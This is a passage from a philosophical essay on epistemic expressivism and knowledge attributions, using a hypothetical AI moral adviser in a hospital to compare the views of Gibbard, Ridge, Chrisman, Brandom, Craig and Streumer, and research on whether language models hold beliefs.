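Priya does learn the answer, because Ana's note states it. But unlike the adviser, she is relying on a colleague's note, so whether she may stop checking depends on whether Ana is a good judge of advisers. She can stop if she trusts Ana, but if she thinks Ana is too easily impressed by machines, she should keep checking, even if the adviser does know.

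Ana's remark may still influence Priya, even though it isn't addressed to her. Sinan Dogramaci, whom Grajner quotes, says that when we evaluate other people's beliefs, we tend to lead our hearers to follow the rules we have endorsed. If Ana says the adviser knows, Priya may start to trust verdicts reached in the same way, including some that Ana has never seen. Anyone who thinks a machine can't be under norms could keep this part of Kappel's account and say that "it knows" is really advice to the machine's users. The account would then be close to Gibbard's plan to rely.

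"The adviser is a moral knower" is less useful to Priya than "the adviser knows that you can't hide it". The k-norms apply to one belief at a time, and Ana can't endorse them in advance for every answer if she expects one in ten to be wrong. Her general claim can mean only that many of the answers are good enough for someone to stop checking, so Priya can't tell from it whether tonight's answer is one of them.

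The developer could help by having the adviser mark each answer as settled or open. Suppose it marked 60 of its 100 test answers as settled, and matched the panel's verdict on 59 of those (about 98 percent) and on 31 of the 40 open ones (about 78 percent). If Ana thinks the panel was mostly right and that 98 percent is good enough here, she could tell Priya to act on the settled answers and phone the committee about the rest.

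## What a knowledge attribution still describes

Priya, the night doctor, may never have heard of the adviser before she finds Ana's note. When she reads "The adviser knows you can't hide it", she learns that Ana thinks the question is closed. She also seems to learn that the adviser has a view on the matter and did not pick its answer at random. If Ana had only endorsed relying on the adviser, we would have to explain how Priya learned this about it.

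An endorsement can carry information. A meat inspector who stamps a carcass permits its sale, and a butcher who knows the inspector's standards can tell from the stamp that the animal was free of tuberculosis. Expressivists disagree about whether this kind of information is part of what a knowledge claim expresses or something hearers infer.

### Pure and hybrid accounts

On a pure account, "Mary knows that it is raining" expresses only a practical attitude, such as Gibbard's plan to rely on Mary's judgment. A hearer might infer that Mary has looked outside, but the speaker has not said so, just as someone might infer that a neighbor picking up an umbrella expects rain, though the neighbor has said nothing about the weather. On a hybrid account, the claim also expresses ordinary beliefs about Mary. Ridge calls such accounts "ecumenical" and defends one in *Expressivism and Epistemology* (2007).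 Duval and Côté-Bouchard also count Chrisman's 2007 account as hybrid.

Hybrid and pure accounts differ when the speaker is wrong about the knower. Suppose Mary came in through the underground garage and has no opinion about the weather. Someone who said that she knew it was raining expressed a false belief about her on a hybrid account, but on a pure account they expressed a plan that depended on a false belief. Most people would take the remark back by saying "I was wrong, she had no idea", which sounds more like correcting a statement than dropping a plan. A pure expressivist can reply that "I was wrong" only rejects the earlier attitude, so the evidence is slight. Still, a hybrid account explains more simply why nobody credits a thermometer with knowledge, which is that people don't think thermometers believe anything.

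Chrisman adapts a device from Ayer to show how one sentence can both describe and endorse. He writes out the descriptive part and adds special exclamation marks for the attitude. "Charity is good" becomes "Norms N encourage charity!!", where the marks show that the speaker accepts N. Ana's claim would become "Norms N entitle the adviser to its true belief that the doctor can't hide the diagnosis!!" Ben could agree with the whole description and still refuse to add the marks.

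### Ridge's five components

Ridge describes the state of mind behind a knowledge claim in more detail. In the passage that Valencia Pacheco quotes, someone who says "S knows that p" is in a state with at least these components:

1. The speaker believes that S believes p.
2. The speaker believes that p is true.
3. The speaker endorses certain procedures for deciding what to believe.
4. The speaker believes that S's judgment is under the control of those procedures, of procedures close enough to them where p is concerned, or of better-informed successors to them.
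5. The speaker believes that there are no further descriptive facts that would be enough, if S learned them, for those procedures to tell S to give up p.

The endorsement is the practical component, and Ridge presents the others as beliefs. Suppose the speaker saw Mary look out of the window at the raindrops, and endorses believing that it is raining when one sees raindrops. The speaker then believes that seeing raindrops led Mary to her judgment. This belief is about Mary and the raindrops, not the speaker's approval of the procedure. Similarly, if I say "I love this song, and it was a hit in 1985", the second half is about the song and would be true even if I hated it.

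### Whether the adviser believes its verdict

To know that the doctor must not hide the diagnosis, the adviser has to believe it. If the adviser is a language model, a system trained to predict text, whether it believes anything is controversial.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. A system might have beliefs it could not put into words. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, Ana can't treat the adviser's answer as a statement of what it believes.

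Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief appeals to some combination of the two. They find strong evidence that models have the representations. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board to it. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could then tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether models have stable enough dispositions to act.

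Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for stable patterns in what models say and decide. They took 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease, and gave each model 16 requests about every case. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient is ill, a single number for that patient should predict its responses to all 16 requests. For the most capable models, these predictions put responses in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of these models but grant that a skeptic could accept all their results and deny that the models believe anything. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks no behavioral test could show that a model is committed to what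 it says, because commitment requires a place in a practice where people hold one another to account.

Testers could adapt Smolin and Wilder's method to the adviser. They could ask it for its verdict, its confidence, a letter to the patient, and a reply to a colleague who has already hidden a diagnosis, then check whether one number predicts all four. Bets would be harder to include, because nobody could say who had won without taking a side on the moral question.

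They would also have to check that the belief lasts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the probabilities the models gave depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. If the adviser is like this, it might believe the verdict in Ana's conversation but not in the one Priya starts at night. Ana's note would then be true of her own conversation, which Priya can't consult.

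Moral beliefs raise another problem for anyone who is also an expressivist about ethics. A knowledge claim expresses the speaker's attitude, but the adviser must be the one who judges that hiding the diagnosis is wrong. If moral judgments are practical attitudes, the adviser must have such an attitude. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests that theories of this kind fit AI poorly, because a future system might reason morally without emotions or desires. Lu also argues that current models don't reason morally at all, because they only predict the next word and can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. But the fact that a model only predicts doesn't show that it lacks moral reasoning, since the Othello model only predicted moves and still formed a representation of the board.

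An expressivist could require less than an emotion, perhaps only a state that leads the adviser to advise against hiding diagnoses, to refuse to draft a misleading letter, and to object when a colleague proposes one. Tests can show whether the adviser has such a state. Whether that state counts as a moral belief depends partly on one's theory of belief, so some disagreement may remain after the tests. To see how the other components work, suppose that Ana and Ben both think the adviser believes its verdict.

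### What Ana supplies

Ana also believes that the verdict is true. A complete record of the adviser's workings would show how it reached its answer, but not whether a doctor may hide a diagnosis. Someone who says "Mary knows it's raining" also believes that it is raining, which is an ordinary belief about the weather. For an expressivist about ethics, Ana's belief is at least partly a practical attitude against hiding diagnoses. "The adviser knows you can't hide it" is therefore less purely descriptive than "Mary knows it's raining", even if "knows" works the same way in both.

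Ana also chooses which procedures to endorse. She thinks anyone facing this question should find out what the patient wants to know, imagine how she would feel on learning the truth later, and look at similar cases. How broadly Ana states a procedure can matter. Duval and Côté-Bouchard note that the speaker who credits Mary with knowledge might endorse a rule about raindrops or a more general one about trusting what one sees, and for Mary the choice makes little difference. For the adviser, "tell competent patients their diagnosis" gives the right answer in this case but the wrong one for a competent patient who has asked not to hear it. "Find out what competent patients want to know, and respect it" gives the right answer in both. If Ana endorses only the broader procedure, an adviser that follows the narrower one may not meet her standards, even though it gave the right answer.

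Valencia Pacheco thinks that Ridge, like Gibbard, still has to distinguish good reasons for an endorsement from bad ones. The beliefs that a hybrid account adds do not help, because the difficulty is about the endorsement.

### What controls the verdict

Ridge requires that the procedures actually control the judgment, so it isn't enough that the judgment would have passed them. This rules out Carl and his coin. It is also why the adviser's 90 percent agreement with the panel isn't enough for Ana's claim, just as the 85 percent in Kappel's example didn't settle whether S knew.

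An AI system is unlikely to reason exactly as Ana does, so the looser options in Ridge's fourth component matter. The adviser might follow a cruder rule, that competent adults decide who hears their medical news. In the case of the hidden diagnosis, this rule could be close enough to Ana's procedure, even if the two would give different answers about a genetic test whose result also concerned the patient's sister. Or the adviser might use a better-informed version of Ana's procedure, drawing on interviews with thousands of frightened patients, whereas Ana may guess what they want from the few she has met.

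Researchers can investigate these questions about what happens inside the adviser. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that they can locate components of a model that change its moral answers. They can also find the cases where the adviser's procedure and Ana's diverge. But if the two differ on one case in 50, Ana still has to decide whether that is close enough.

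The last component rules out another kind of luck. Dharmottara's travelers saw what looked like water, and believing one's eyes is usually a good procedure. But the same procedure would have required them to give up their belief if they had learned that they were looking at a mirage, so they did not know there was water. Similarly, suppose the adviser relied on a psychiatrist's note saying that the patient was competent, but a clerk had put the note in the wrong file. The patient happens to be competent, although nobody has assessed her. The adviser is right, but if it learns of the mix-up, it should withdraw its answer until somebody has examined her.

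Ridge's condition may be too strict if one misleading fact is enough to break it. Suppose the note was genuine, but a second psychiatrist has just written, mistakenly, that the patient is not competent. The adviser hasn't seen the second note. If it had, it should have given up its verdict, so on Ridge's account it doesn't know, although many people would say it does. Ridge could instead ask what the procedures would recommend if the adviser learned all the relevant facts, including the second psychiatrist's mistake. But the travelers would also keep their belief if they learned everything, because they would learn about the water under the rock. It is hard to see how one version of the condition could give the intuitive answer in both cases.

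However Ridge resolves this, the condition concerns more than the adviser. Engineers could examine every part of the system without discovering that a clerk had misfiled a note. When Ana says the adviser knows, she is also trusting the hospital's records.

### Two ways for Ana and Ben to disagree

Ana and Ben share the verdict and now agree that the adviser believes it, but they can still disagree about what controls its judgment. Suppose both endorse finding out what the patient wants and respecting it. Ana thinks the adviser does this, while Ben suspects that it has only learned to side against families. Testers give the adviser 40 altered cases. They change what the patient wants in 20 of them, and the adviser changes its answer in 19. In the other 20, they change only how strongly the family objects, and the adviser changes its answer in one. If Ben accepts that the test was fair, he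 should give up his suspicion.

Or Ana and Ben might agree about how the adviser works but disagree about whether to endorse it. Suppose both think it compares each new case with thousands of decided ones and follows the closest. Ana thinks this is a good way to reach a moral verdict, and points out that judges do much the same. Ben thinks that a person who decides only by precedent hasn't thought about the patient at all. More tests on the adviser could only confirm how it works, which they already agree on.

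Chrisman's contrast between beliefs and intentions helps explain the difference. When two people believe incompatible things, their disagreement presupposes a fact about which of them is right, but it does not by itself presuppose such a fact when one intends that a door stay open and the other that it stay shut. Ben could still change his mind, perhaps after reading how often reasoning from principles has led hospitals to act cruelly. But what he read would be evidence about ways of judging, and he would have to decide how much it mattered.

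Ana can find out which disagreement they are having by asking Ben, "If it did work the way I think it does, would you say that it knows?" If he says yes, they should run the tests; otherwise, the tests can wait. People may also move from one disagreement to the other without noticing. After the 40 altered cases, Ben might say, "All right, it follows the patient's wishes, but it's still only matching cases." Ana may feel that he is refusing to accept the evidence, though he has accepted it and raised a different objection.

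Agreement can be misleading in the same way. Priya might also say that the adviser knows, because she believes it reasons from principles. She would take this back if she learned that it only compares cases, whereas Ana would be pleased to hear it. Both praise the adviser with the same sentence, but at least one of them is wrong about how it works.

The disagreement over procedures also shows how much a hybrid account still depends on attitudes. Ana believes that comparing cases controls the adviser's verdict, and Ben believes that reasoning from principles doesn't control it. Both beliefs can be true, so if Ana and Ben disagree about whether the adviser knows, they must disagree in the procedures they endorse. Lenman (2019), in *An ecumenical matter?*, presses a similar point against Ridge's hybrid account of moral and other normative judgments. Ridge hopes that the beliefs in a hybrid state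 can explain the logic of moral sentences, such as the role of "if", which pure expressivists struggle to explain. Lenman answers that this works only if the attitudes are already consistent with one another, in a way that the beliefs can't explain. He concludes that the best way to repair Ridge's account would in effect turn it back into a pure expressivist one.

If Lenman is right, hybrid accounts lose one of their main advantages. But the case for including beliefs is probably stronger for "knows" than for "wrong". Someone can condemn lying without having a particular liar in mind, but it is hard to make sense of someone who says that Mary knows it is raining yet has no opinion on whether she believes it.

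### Praise without information

Leo has never used the adviser and knows only its name, which he saw on a hospital poster, but he tells a friend that it is a moral knower. On Ridge's account, whether he is misusing the word depends on what he believes. If he assumes that the adviser considers cases carefully, as he thinks anyone should, he is using "knows" correctly. He shouldn't make the claim without evidence for that assumption, but an unfounded claim can still use the word correctly.

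He also doesn't need to be able to describe the adviser's procedures. Patients who have no idea how to read a scan still say that a radiologist knows what it shows. They endorse looking closely and learning from past mistakes, and assume that radiologists do this more expertly.

Suppose, however, that Leo's friend asks whether the adviser might be choosing its answers at random, and Leo replies, "It might, for all I care. It still knows." He has the endorsement without the beliefs. His friend would reasonably wonder whether he understood the word "knows" or only meant that he would do whatever the adviser said. A pure account has more difficulty explaining what is wrong with his reply if he sincerely plans to rely on the adviser. Gibbard could say that nobody can plan to rely on a judgment while allowing that there may be no judgment to rely on. That seems right, but it makes a belief about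 the adviser a condition of having the plan, so his account would differ little from a hybrid one.

### Information without praise

Ingrid built the adviser. She knows what each part of it does, what its training contained, and how it would answer any likely question. She agrees that the doctor must not hide the diagnosis, but says the adviser doesn't know that.

A descriptivist will say that Ingrid has missed something. If knowing is a matter of fact, then either the adviser doesn't know, or Ingrid, despite her expertise, hasn't grasped some fact about it. So the example can't refute descriptivism, because a descriptivist won't accept that Ingrid knows everything about the adviser and is still free to say either that it knows or that it doesn't.

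On Ridge's account, Ingrid's refusal makes sense if she doesn't endorse the procedures that control the verdict. She may think that nobody should decide what to tell a frightened patient by comparing files. She need not have overlooked any fact about the adviser, and she is using "knows" as everyone else does. Ana can tell Ingrid that she is wrong, and would then be endorsing the procedures that Ingrid rejects.

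Ingrid's refusal to say that the adviser knows is harder to defend if she says that her colleague Marta, who reached the same verdict in the same way, does know. She would have to identify a relevant difference between them, perhaps that Marta has beliefs and the adviser doesn't, or that whoever reaches a verdict should have to live with its consequences. If she can't find a difference that she is willing to apply to other cases, she is inconsistent, but she still hasn't misused the word "know". We would suspect her of misusing it only if she refused to say that anyone knew anything, however much she approved of how they had reached their opinion.

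An afternoon of testing could show that Leo was wrong about how the adviser works. No test would show that Ingrid was wrong about this, because she could have predicted the results. To change her mind, Ana would have to persuade her that comparing cases is a good way to decide what to tell a patient.

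## Endorsement without expressivism: Brandom and Craig

Ana and Ingrid disagree about whether comparing cases is a good way to decide what to tell a patient. Expressivists say that each of them voices a practical attitude, closer to a desire than to a belief. But people also endorse arguments, and it is not obvious that this involves wanting or planning anything. A student who accepts a proof in geometry has endorsed it, though she may not care about triangles. If attributing knowledge to someone is endorsement of this kind, philosophers can agree that Ana does more than describe the adviser and still reject expressivism.

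### Three things a speaker does

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, asks what people are doing when they take someone to know something, which is also where epistemic expressivists begin. His answer follows the traditional conditions of belief, justification and truth. If Ana says that Maria knows it is raining, Ana does three things:

- She attributes to Maria a commitment to the claim that it is raining.
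- She attributes to Maria an entitlement to that commitment.
- She undertakes the same commitment herself.

To be committed to a claim is to take a stand on it, and this has consequences. Someone committed to the claim that a ball is red is also committed to its being colored, cannot consistently add that it is green, and can defend the claim by pointing out that the ball is scarlet. To be entitled to a commitment is to have a right to it. Carl is committed to the claim that slavery is wrong, but he isn't entitled to it because he decided by tossing a coin. So someone who shares his verdict can say "I know that slavery is wrong and Carl doesn't", which was hard to explain if "knows" expressed only confidence in the verdict.

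Ana's own commitment replaces the truth condition. Brandom thinks that calling Maria's belief true means endorsing the claim oneself, and that philosophers go wrong when they look for a special property of the belief. He compares this to promising. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport takes on an obligation rather than noticing a fact about the drive. Quasi-realists say similar things about truth, but Ana's endorsement involves no desire, only the same kind of commitment that anyone makes in believing it is raining.

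### Potsherds and barns

Knowers do not always need to be able to give reasons. Brandom describes an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking, though she cannot say how. She distrusts these first impressions and runs chemical tests before reporting anything. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her impressions are reliable. When a test confirms one, they can say that she already knew. They have a reason to trust her impression, even though she thinks she has none.

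Brandom says that when her colleagues call her reliable, they endorse an inference from "she takes this fragment to be Toltec" to "this fragment is Toltec". They are willing to use her judgments as premises in their own reasoning, including reasoning about what to do. This is very close to Gibbard's plan to rely on a judgment. Brandom's account also covers "knows whether", because the colleagues can endorse the inference before she has seen the fragment. But Brandom explains reliance as accepting a kind of reasoning, and does not say that this requires a desire-like state. Gibbard could reply that accepting a kind of reasoning is itself a plan about what to believe.

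A descriptivist may object that reliability is a plain fact about how often a method gets the right answer. Brandom replies that there is no such fact until we say which cases to count. He borrows Alvin Goldman's example of a driver who looks at a barn and believes it is a barn. The driver doesn't realize that it is the only real barn in the county, which also has 999 fake barn fronts that look just like barns. Brandom adds that the rest of the state has only real barns, while most of the apparent barns in the rest of the country are fake. To put numbers on this, suppose that there are 50 states with 100 counties each, that every county has 1,000 things that look like barns, and that 999 of them are fake in every county outside this state.

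| Cases we count | Real barns | Things that look like barns | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The state | 99,001 | 100,000 | 99% |
| The country | 103,901 | 5,000,000 | 2% |

The driver's way of spotting barns is very reliable in the state but very unreliable in the county and the country. If we count only this one look at this barn, it is perfectly reliable. Brandom argues that nothing in the world makes one of these ways of counting the correct one. In his view, each corresponds to a different inference. "He thinks he sees a barn, and he is in this state" is a good reason to conclude that there is a barn, but "He thinks he sees a barn, and he is in this county" is a poor one.

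The adviser's test results raise the same problem. Suppose the patient is dying, and the adviser matched the panel in 19 of the 20 test cases about hidden diagnoses but only 6 of the 10 about dying patients. Ana might go by the higher figure and Ben by the lower. Brandom can explain why they reach different conclusions, but he doesn't tell someone who has both figures which to use. In the barn example, most people who knew the whole map would go by the county. A descriptivist could take this as evidence that some choices of cases are better than others, whoever makes them. Brandom has shown that a success rate means little until we choose a class of cases, but he hasn't ruled out that some further fact makes one choice correct.

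### A box with two lights

Suppose the hospital also buys a cheaper box that shows a red light for "you may not" and a green light for "you may". It gives no reasons, but its answers match the panel's as often as the adviser's do. Ana can endorse the inference from the red light to the conclusion that the doctor may not hide the diagnosis, just as a gardener can infer from a thermometer that it is freezing. So we can easily call instruments reliable in Brandom's sense.

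Reliability is not enough for knowledge, because a knower must first have a commitment. Brandom points out that iron reliably rusts in wet places, and that someone can train a parrot to say "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot isn't claiming that anything is red, because it doesn't treat its words as implying that the thing is colored or as ruling out that it is green. Likewise, the box does nothing with its red light that would make the light a verdict about patients.

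The adviser is harder to classify. It can draw consequences from what it has said, and may withdraw a statement when a user shows that it conflicts with another. Testers could check whether it uses its verdict as a premise, for instance by asking it for a letter telling the patient that her results were clear. If it refuses because the letter would hide the diagnosis, it is doing something the parrot can't. Whether it has undertaken a commitment is still disputable, and Fenoglio would probably say it hasn't.

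If the adviser has commitments, it need not be able to give a reason for every verdict, since the pottery expert can't either. But Brandom thinks such cases must be exceptions. People who never gave reasons might be reliable, but they could not treat one another as reliable, because calling someone reliable is giving a reason to believe what they say.

Ben wanted the adviser to give the reasons that actually led to its verdict. Brandom repeats a story about workers who reliably sort newly hatched chicks by sex. They believe they do it by sight, but research supposedly found that they do it by smell. Even if they are wrong about their method, we would still say that they know which chicks are male. Ben can reply that anyone can check the sorters' record once the chicks grow up. Nobody can check the adviser's moral verdicts so simply, which gives Ben more reason to care how it reaches them.

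### Chrisman's change of mind

Chrisman gave up his expressivist account of knowledge for a view inspired partly by Brandom. His main reason concerns what a concept is. Some cognitive scientists treat concepts as labels, so that having the concept of red means being able to sort red things from others. Philosophers of logic tend to explain concepts by the inferences they allow. On this view, having the concept "and" includes being able to infer Q from "P and Q".

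Chrisman suspects that expressivists treat "good" as a label for things the speaker approves of. Such a label might explain why people who call something good tend to pursue it, but it doesn't explain what logically follows from calling it good. "Knows" has many such logical connections. For example, if Mary knows that it is raining, it follows that it is raining and that Mary believes it. Chrisman allows that expressivists may find a technical solution to Geach's problem, but thinks they would still miss what is most basic to these concepts.

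On his new view, epistemic inferentialism, "knows" gets its meaning from its role in inference. Some of these inferences lead to intentions. From "I know that the pharmacy is open", Nora may conclude "I shall stop checking", which expresses an intention rather than a prediction. This preserves a link between knowledge and action without making the knowledge claim express a desire.

It also distinguishes causes from reasons. Suppose the family asks Priya why she won't hide the diagnosis. If she says "Because I tend to trust the adviser", she explains what caused her to refuse. If she says "Because the adviser knows that it would be wrong", she is trying to justify her refusal, and the family can argue with her. Chrisman thinks inferentialists can explain why claims like this can serve as justifications. Like expressivists, he hopes to avoid positing special facts about knowledge, and he does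 this by denying that claims with this practical role simply represent the world.

But the practical inferences may not depend on the word "know". As Chrisman notes, we can also expect someone who just asserts that the pharmacy is open to act as if it is. He also hopes that the shared rules for "knows" objectively determine when it applies, as the rules for "and" do. This seems optimistic in the case of the adviser, because Ana and Ben largely agree about what follows if it knows but disagree about what it takes to know. A rule that a knower must have reached the verdict in a good way would not help them, because they disagree about which ways are good.

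### The man in the tree

In a 1990 book, Edward Craig argued that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) summarizes his argument. He imagines a small group of people who depend on one another for information. They all want to know whether a tiger is coming, and a man at the top of a tree is a good informant because he can see farther than those on the ground. A good informant is typically honest, easy to understand, within reach, able to convince the person asking, and likely enough to be right for that person's purposes. The person asking must also be able to recognize the informant as a good one, and being up a tree is a useful sign.

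This is not yet the concept of knowledge, because it applies only to other people who are within reach. Craig describes how it might change as people use it more widely. Someone who recommends an informant to strangers doesn't know how much the strangers have at stake, so the informant must be reliable enough for a demanding stranger, who would not accept a lucky guess. And when people act as a group, they don't mind who can reach the informant, as long as somebody can. Craig does not mean that this happened at a particular time in history, and he thinks people still have the need he starts from.

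The art dealer who knows that his painting is a forgery but lies about it seems to be a counterexample, because he would not count as a good informant in the small group. But once people use the concept to track who has the answer, and not only whom to ask, it is useful for them to say that he knows. Mikkel Gerken similarly objected that someone who says "In 1616, Galileo knew that the Earth orbits the sun" is not suggesting that anybody consult Galileo. Kusch and McKenna reply that the speaker can mean that Galileo was a good informant in 1616. They also allow that knowledge attributions may have several purposes.

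Hannon's *The Importance of Knowledge Ascriptions* develops the idea that we certify informants for other people. We can't tell in advance who will need a piece of information, so marking it as reliable while it is available helps everyone. Ana's note does this for Priya. Kappel had objected that the point of attributing knowledge is to signal when inquiry can stop. Hannon thinks the two purposes are closely connected, because one common way to end an inquiry is to find an informant whose word settles the question. But they don't always go together. In an example of Jessica Brown's that Hannon discusses, a surgeon knows which kidney is diseased but still checks the patient's notes before operating.

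Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information, and thinks that only informants have knowledge. A wet umbrella in the hall is a source of information about the weather, while the person who carried it in can be an informant. The box with two lights is only a source. The adviser seems more like an informant, since Priya can ask it a question and then ask what it meant. But when Ana changes the patient's name to see whether the answer changes, she is using the adviser as a source, much as a doctor presses a rash to see whether it fades. If the adviser turns out to have no beliefs, then on Craig's view it could only ever have been a source.

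### What the purpose leaves open

A descriptivist can accept Craig's story, because a word's purpose does not by itself fix its meaning. McKenna, in *‘Knowledge’ ascriptions, social roles and semantics*, gives the example of someone who says "Smith has good handwriting" to keep Smith from getting a job. The sentence still means only that Smith has good handwriting. Likewise, Ana may say "The adviser knows" to recommend the adviser, even if the sentence only describes the adviser.

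Hilary Kornblith thinks that knowledge is a natural kind, like gold, and that animals have it although they never recommend informants. Gold also has social uses, which we can explain partly by its natural properties, such as its rarity. A descriptivist could similarly say that we use "knows" to recommend informants because knowledge makes them worth recommending. People also use the word without recommending anyone. Lossau, in *Three Things to Do with Knowledge Ascriptions*, notes that we use it to explain and predict behavior, as when we say that a man left early because he knew the road was closed.

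McKenna goes on to argue that purpose can still affect meaning, because using a word for the same purpose over many generations is likely to shape the conditions under which it applies. That seems plausible, but philosophers draw very different conclusions from it. McKenna thinks Craig's story supports a form of contextualism. *Shifting Targets and Disagreements* treats people who disagree about whether someone knows as making conflicting recommendations. So a contextualist can say that Ana recommends the adviser as an informant and Ben advises against it, without becoming an expressivist. O'Sullivan's *Epistemic Fictionalism* (2023) uses the same approach to reach the view that "S knows that p" literally says that S is infallible about p, which is almost always false, and that people use it as a metaphor for being well informed. If all these views can accommodate a story like Craig's, the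 story gives little support to expressivism in particular.

### Copying the quasi-realist

Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists about moral and other normative claims can come very close to expressivism. Reductive realists think that wrongness is a property we could also pick out in purely descriptive words. In a crude version of their view, to call lying wrong is to say that the speaker disapproves of lying. If Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, it then seems that he is right to call it wrong and she is right to deny it. But most people would say that at least one of them is mistaken.

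Quasi-realists face similar difficulties with remarks like "I might be mistaken about whether lying is wrong". They may reply that the speaker is expressing a further attitude, such as approval of being willing to revise their disapproval in light of new information. Streumer suggests that reductive realists say instead that the speaker is describing lying as something toward which they have this further attitude. Reductive realists should also say that the attitudes that count are those of whoever is assessing the claim. When Fred assesses Susan's judgment, his own disapproval counts, so he calls her judgment false. Susan likewise calls his false, and neither can say that both are right.

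Streumer then imagines two communities whose members have the same attitudes and accept the same sentences. Expressivism is true of one community, and this version of realism is true of the other. The members would find it very hard to tell which community they belonged to. If asked whether lying is wrong because people disapprove of it, members of both would say no, and might add that it is wrong because it undermines trust. Streumer suggests that the remaining difference between the theories may not matter. But his argument assumes that the quasi-realist's moves work, and he grants that an opponent could instead conclude that something must be wrong with moves that rescue such a crude theory.

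Streumer doesn't discuss knowledge, but a descriptivist could try the same strategy. "S knows that p" would mean that S has a true belief that p, reached by a procedure the assessor accepts. Ana could then call her claim about the adviser true, while Ben could call it false. Nora could take back her first remark about the pharmacy, because she would now be assessing it by her stricter standards. John MacFarlane already defends a relativist view on which the assessor's standards determine whether a knowledge claim is true.

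The copy differs slightly from the original. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that she accepts comparing cases as a procedure, when in fact she never relies on it. On the copied view, she sincerely but falsely believes that the adviser knows. An expressivist would say that she doesn't think it knows, because she lacks the attitude. Her colleagues would find it hard to tell these two states apart, and it is not clear why they should care. So Streumer's suggestion seems to apply to knowledge too, but only for descriptivists who let the answer depend on the assessor. Most descriptivists think that the adviser either knows or doesn't, whoever is asking, so they would find both the original and the copy unsatisfactory.

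### What depends on expressivism

On any of these views, Ana commits herself to the verdict when she says that the adviser knows it, and the adviser's matches with the panel don't by themselves show that it is reliable. The box with two lights knows nothing about medical ethics, however often it is right. Ana can also recommend the adviser to Priya by saying that it knows, whether recommending is part of what "knows" means or only a use of the word.

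The views differ over whether Ana and Ben could agree on every fact about the adviser and still disagree about whether it knows. Most descriptivists would say one of them must then be mistaken about knowledge. Expressivists can deny this, but so can relativists, and perhaps inferentialists like Chrisman.

Expressivism is needed only for a narrower claim about Ana's state of mind. If she says that the adviser knows but never plans to rely on its judgment, Gibbard has to deny that she really thinks it knows. On Brandom's account, she may have undertaken a commitment that she is failing to keep, as people sometimes do with promises. Priya could then fairly ask her why she is still phoning the ethics committee to check the adviser's answers if the adviser knows.

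## Objections to treating knowledge claims as endorsements

When Priya asks Ana why she still phones the ethics committee if the adviser knows, Priya assumes that thinking the adviser knows should affect what Ana does. Expressivists need this assumption because they say a knowledge claim expresses a desire-like attitude, and desires, unlike beliefs, move people to act. Duval and Côté-Bouchard argue that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of what this attitude moves people to do.

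Expressivists can't avoid the question by calling the attitude a belief in some thin sense. Once they assert all the same sentences as realists, the attitude's power to motivate is their best remaining way to distinguish the two views. Adding ordinary beliefs about the knower doesn't help either, because the resulting hybrid state still contains the endorsement and should motivate people to do the same things. So this objection threatens hybrid accounts as much as pure ones.

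### Believing on purpose

Perhaps the attitude moves people to believe things. A scientist who says "I wish the results had been different, but I ought to believe them" usually does come to believe them. Boult and Köhler (2020), in *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation*, distinguish two senses of "moves". In the strict sense, an attitude moves someone by leading them to form an intention, as wanting tea leads a person to intend to fill the kettle. If a judgment moved people to believe things in this sense, they could believe something by intending to. Most philosophers think this is impossible, or nearly so. Nobody could believe that there is an elephant in the next room just because they were offered $1,000 to believe it. They could go and look, but looking is an action, and they still would not be choosing what to believe about the room.

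Veli Mitova thinks that such judgments do move people to believe, and points out that we believe for reasons, just as we act for reasons. Boult and Köhler reply that this doesn't show that we intend our beliefs. A runner, for example, may bend her knees intentionally without specifically intending to bend them.

Expressivists could fall back on a looser sense of motivation, in which the judgment disposes people to believe something without their forming an intention. But some causes that bypass intention aren't motivation even in this sense. A reminder of a car crash may make someone tremble, which isn't comparable to being moved by a judgment. Boult and Köhler therefore ask expressivists to explain what loose motivation is, how it differs from other causes, and what it has in common with the strict kind.

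Plans are an obvious model, since they organize our intentions and a similar state might organize our beliefs. Boult and Köhler think this leads to a dilemma. If the state controls beliefs as plans control intentions, it is strict motivation again, and people can believe at will. If it controls them in some other way, the comparison with plans doesn't explain how. They leave open whether someone could give a better account.

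Duval and Côté-Bouchard doubt that a new kind of motivation is needed to explain how people get from "I ought to believe that it is raining" to "it is raining". If the first claim expresses an ordinary belief, as the rival view holds, people can simply infer the second from it, just as they infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet".

This objection seems too quick to me. When we infer, one state of mind leads to another for a reason, without any intention to believe something. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that accepting a rule of inference can't just be believing one more premise, because we would then need a further rule to apply that premise. So any account of inference needs a state that guides belief without being another belief, and expressivists might say that endorsing a rule is such a state. They would still have to explain why it should be compared to a desire, when it could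 simply be part of how we form beliefs.

Belief is an odd candidate for what the attitude produces in most knowledge claims about other people. When Ana says the adviser knows that the doctor must not hide the diagnosis, she already believes that the doctor must not hide it, so the attitude cannot produce that belief in her.

### Inquiries, habits and the feeling of a mistake

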